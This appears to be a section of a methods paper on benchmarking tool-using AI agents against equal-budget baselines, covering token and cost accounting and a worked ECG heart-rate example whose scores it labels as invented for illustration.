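Few teams have the resources to do every run on every question. To choose a system to deploy, they only need to compare the complete agent with the best complete alternative. To measure what tools add, researchers need a run with the real tools and a direct-answer run with an equal budget. If the equal-budget run consists of repeated attempts, any single attempt can also serve as the plain direct answer, so no separate run is needed. To measure what calling the tools adds, researchers need a run with the real tools and a run with the tool outputs in the prompt.

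The oracle run is the easiest to drop, particularly if the tools are already accurate. The no-op run can go next, since it helps explain a loss but doesn't change the size of the overall gain. Instead of dropping these runs, researchers can do both on a random sample of the questions. They should keep the questions that need no tool, which are easy to write and reveal problems that a test with only tool questions would miss.

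### Matching the budget by tokens, money or time

Agents usually use more resources per question than models that answer directly. For example, *The Tool Illusion* (2026) reports that giving tools to web-browsing agents generally increased the number of tokens they used. An equal-budget baseline lets a model without tools use the same amount of resources as the agent, but researchers first have to choose which resources to count.

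Dong and Shigida gave each method in their programming test the same budget of up to $2 or 50 model calls per problem. The methods were one long run of a coding agent, three agent runs with a third of the money each, and repeated single answers without tools. The single answers solved more problems under both limits, even though the agent used prompt caching, which lowers the price of text that the model has already processed.

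They also derive a rule for choosing between methods. Suppose each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p. A budget of C dollars pays for C / c attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is

(1 − p)^(C / c)

The best method for a large budget is the one with the highest value of −ln(1 − p) / c, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds and c is the cost of that attempt. If a direct answer succeeds 20% of the time and costs $0.05, its value is 4.5. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time and costs $0.50, its value is 1.8. For the $0.50 cost of one agent attempt, ten direct answers would include at least one correct solution 89% of the time.

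The rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever the problem. If the model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, its average is also 20%, but ten attempts are no better than one. The rule also requires a judge that can pick out the correct attempt.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compares repeated sampling with methods such as self-criticism and debate, none of which use outside tools, on school and competition mathematics. It needs no judge because it takes the model's most common answer. It counts every token a method generates, including criticism that never appears in the answer.

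To match the budgets, Mirzaei generated 16 independent answers to each question and drew random groups of 1 to 16 from them. This gave a curve of accuracy against cost, so each method could be compared with repeated sampling at the same cost. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling, and in ten the method was reliably worse.

How the baseline combines its attempts also matters. For the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), taking the most common of eight answers scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two sets of problems than asking the model to choose the best one. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the difference was two points or less and could have been due to chance.

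Other methods can use a budget better than repeated sampling. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that several small teams of agents beat both one large team and the same number of agents working alone. Like Dong and Shigida's test, this approach requires a way to identify the best result.

Counting tokens requires a further choice. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) separates the tokens that a model generates, the tokens that tools return, and the input tokens sent to the model. Every call sends the whole conversation again, so the total input over T calls is

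input tokens = Σ |Q, A₁, O₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁|, summed over t = 1 to T

where Q is the question, A is what the model writes at each step, O is what the tool returns, and the bars count the tokens.

Suppose an agent reads a 500-token prompt, writes a 60-token tool request, receives a 20-token result and writes a 40-token answer. It generates 100 tokens in total. Its input is 1,080 tokens, because it reads 500 before the request and 580 before the answer, when the prompt, request and result are all included. A direct answer takes 350 input tokens and generates 40. If generated tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the agent costs 2.9 times as much as a direct answer, though it generates only 2.5 times as many tokens. If the tool instead returns 2,000 tokens, such as a full list of heartbeats, the agent costs 6.5 times as much, but the ratio of generated tokens is still 2.5.

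Generated tokens are a good measure for research on what tools add, because they don't depend on prices or hardware. Money is better for a deployment decision, provided it includes the cost of running the tools. Time matters when a doctor is waiting, although it depends on hardware and on how many attempts can run at once. It can also give a very different result from token counts. In Liang and colleagues' system, the first question about a new examination took 8.7 seconds, of which the language model took only 2.1. Reading the films and running the measurement networks took most of the rest.

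### The protocol applied to a heart-rate question

Suppose researchers want to know what a measurement program adds to a model that can read pictures of ECGs. They collect one recording from each of 200 patients. Cardiologists mark the heartbeats, and an answer is correct if it is within five beats per minute of the heart rate calculated from those marks. The scores below are invented to show how to read the results.

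| Condition | What the model receives | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The ECG picture, the question "What is the heart rate in this recording?" and an instruction to reason before answering | 40 |
| Equal-budget direct answer | The same prompt several times, until the model has generated as many tokens as the agent does on average. The median is its answer | 44 |
| No-op tool | The same prompt, a description of the measurement program and a statement that using it is optional. Every call returns "no measurement available" | 38 |
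| Tool output in the prompt | The same prompt as for the direct answer, plus the program's result, such as "Measured heart rate: 72 beats per minute" | 93 |
| Real tool | The same prompt as for the no-op tool, but the program works | 88 |
| Oracle tool | The same prompt again, but the program returns the rate from the cardiologists' marks | 94 |

Each difference between two conditions has its own meaning.

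| Difference | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budget − direct | +4 | What extra computation adds |
| Real tool − equal budget | +44 | What the tool adds beyond extra computation |
| Output in prompt − equal budget | +49 | What the measurement itself is worth |
| Real tool − output in prompt | −5 | What is lost by leaving the call to the model |
| No-op tool − direct | −2 | What a useless tool does to the model's own reading |
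| Oracle tool − real tool | +6 | What a perfect measurement program would add |

The total gain over a direct answer is 48 points, or 4 + 49 − 5. Comparing only the direct answer with the real tool would show the total gain but not the three effects that produce it.

The intermediate runs also show what to improve. If the model scored 70% with the real tool but still scored 93% with the program's output in the prompt, it would be failing to call the program or misusing its result, and better instructions might help. If it scored 70% in both of those runs and 94% with the oracle tool, the program would be misreading the recordings. If it scored 70% even with the oracle tool, better measurements wouldn't help.

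The reference rate has to come from the cardiologists' marks. If it came from the program that produced the output in the prompt, that output would score close to 100% on any recording, however noisy, which would hide the program's errors.

The test should also include questions such as "What is a normal resting heart rate?", which needs no tool, and "What is this patient's blood pressure?", which an ECG can't answer. To assess safety, the researchers could count how often each system reports a rate between 60 and 100 when the true rate is below 40 or above 150. The test needs enough recordings with very slow or fast rates to analyse them separately, since an ordinary sample of 200 patients might contain only two or three. A few recordings with a loose electrode would show whether the agent reports that the measurement failed.

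### When the model can't read the recording

Chung and colleagues built ECG-Agent on backbones that accept only text. One might object that these models can't process a recording without a tool, so no tool-free baseline can receive the same information.

A text-only model that answers directly, without seeing the recording, can only guess a typical heart rate, and repeating the guess doesn't help. Its score is still useful as a minimum, because it shows how well a system can do from common answers alone. But a large win over that score mostly shows that the question can't be answered well without the recording.

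The objection doesn't apply to the run with the tool output in the prompt. A text-only model can read "72 beats per minute", so researchers can still measure what calling the tool adds. It also doesn't apply when the original information is text. In Liang and colleagues' 500 text questions, Qwen3-8B had the patient's measurements with or without tools, and the 14-point gain with tools came from help with formulas and guidelines.

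The recording itself can also be written as text. Oh and colleagues gave their baselines each stretch of recording both as a picture and as a list of numbers. At 100 values per second, ten seconds of ECG is only 1,000 numbers. But on the ECG alone, none of the five general models scored above 0.131 on macro-F1, compared with 0.393 for the trained model. Having the same information doesn't mean that a model can use it. A measurement program adds no new information, but it puts what is in the recording into a form that the model can use.

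Researchers can find out which part of the program's work matters by giving a text-only model the raw values of the recording, then the times of the heartbeats, then the calculated heart rate. With the times, the model only has to do the arithmetic. If it does well with the times but not with the raw values, the program's main contribution is finding the heartbeats.

A simpler solution is to build both the agent and the baseline on a model that accepts images, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-5. This may not suit a developer who needs a small text-only model that runs on a phone. The developer can still use the text-only model to measure how much calling tools helps, but should compare the agent with the best image-reading model that would run on the same phone when deciding whether to deploy it.
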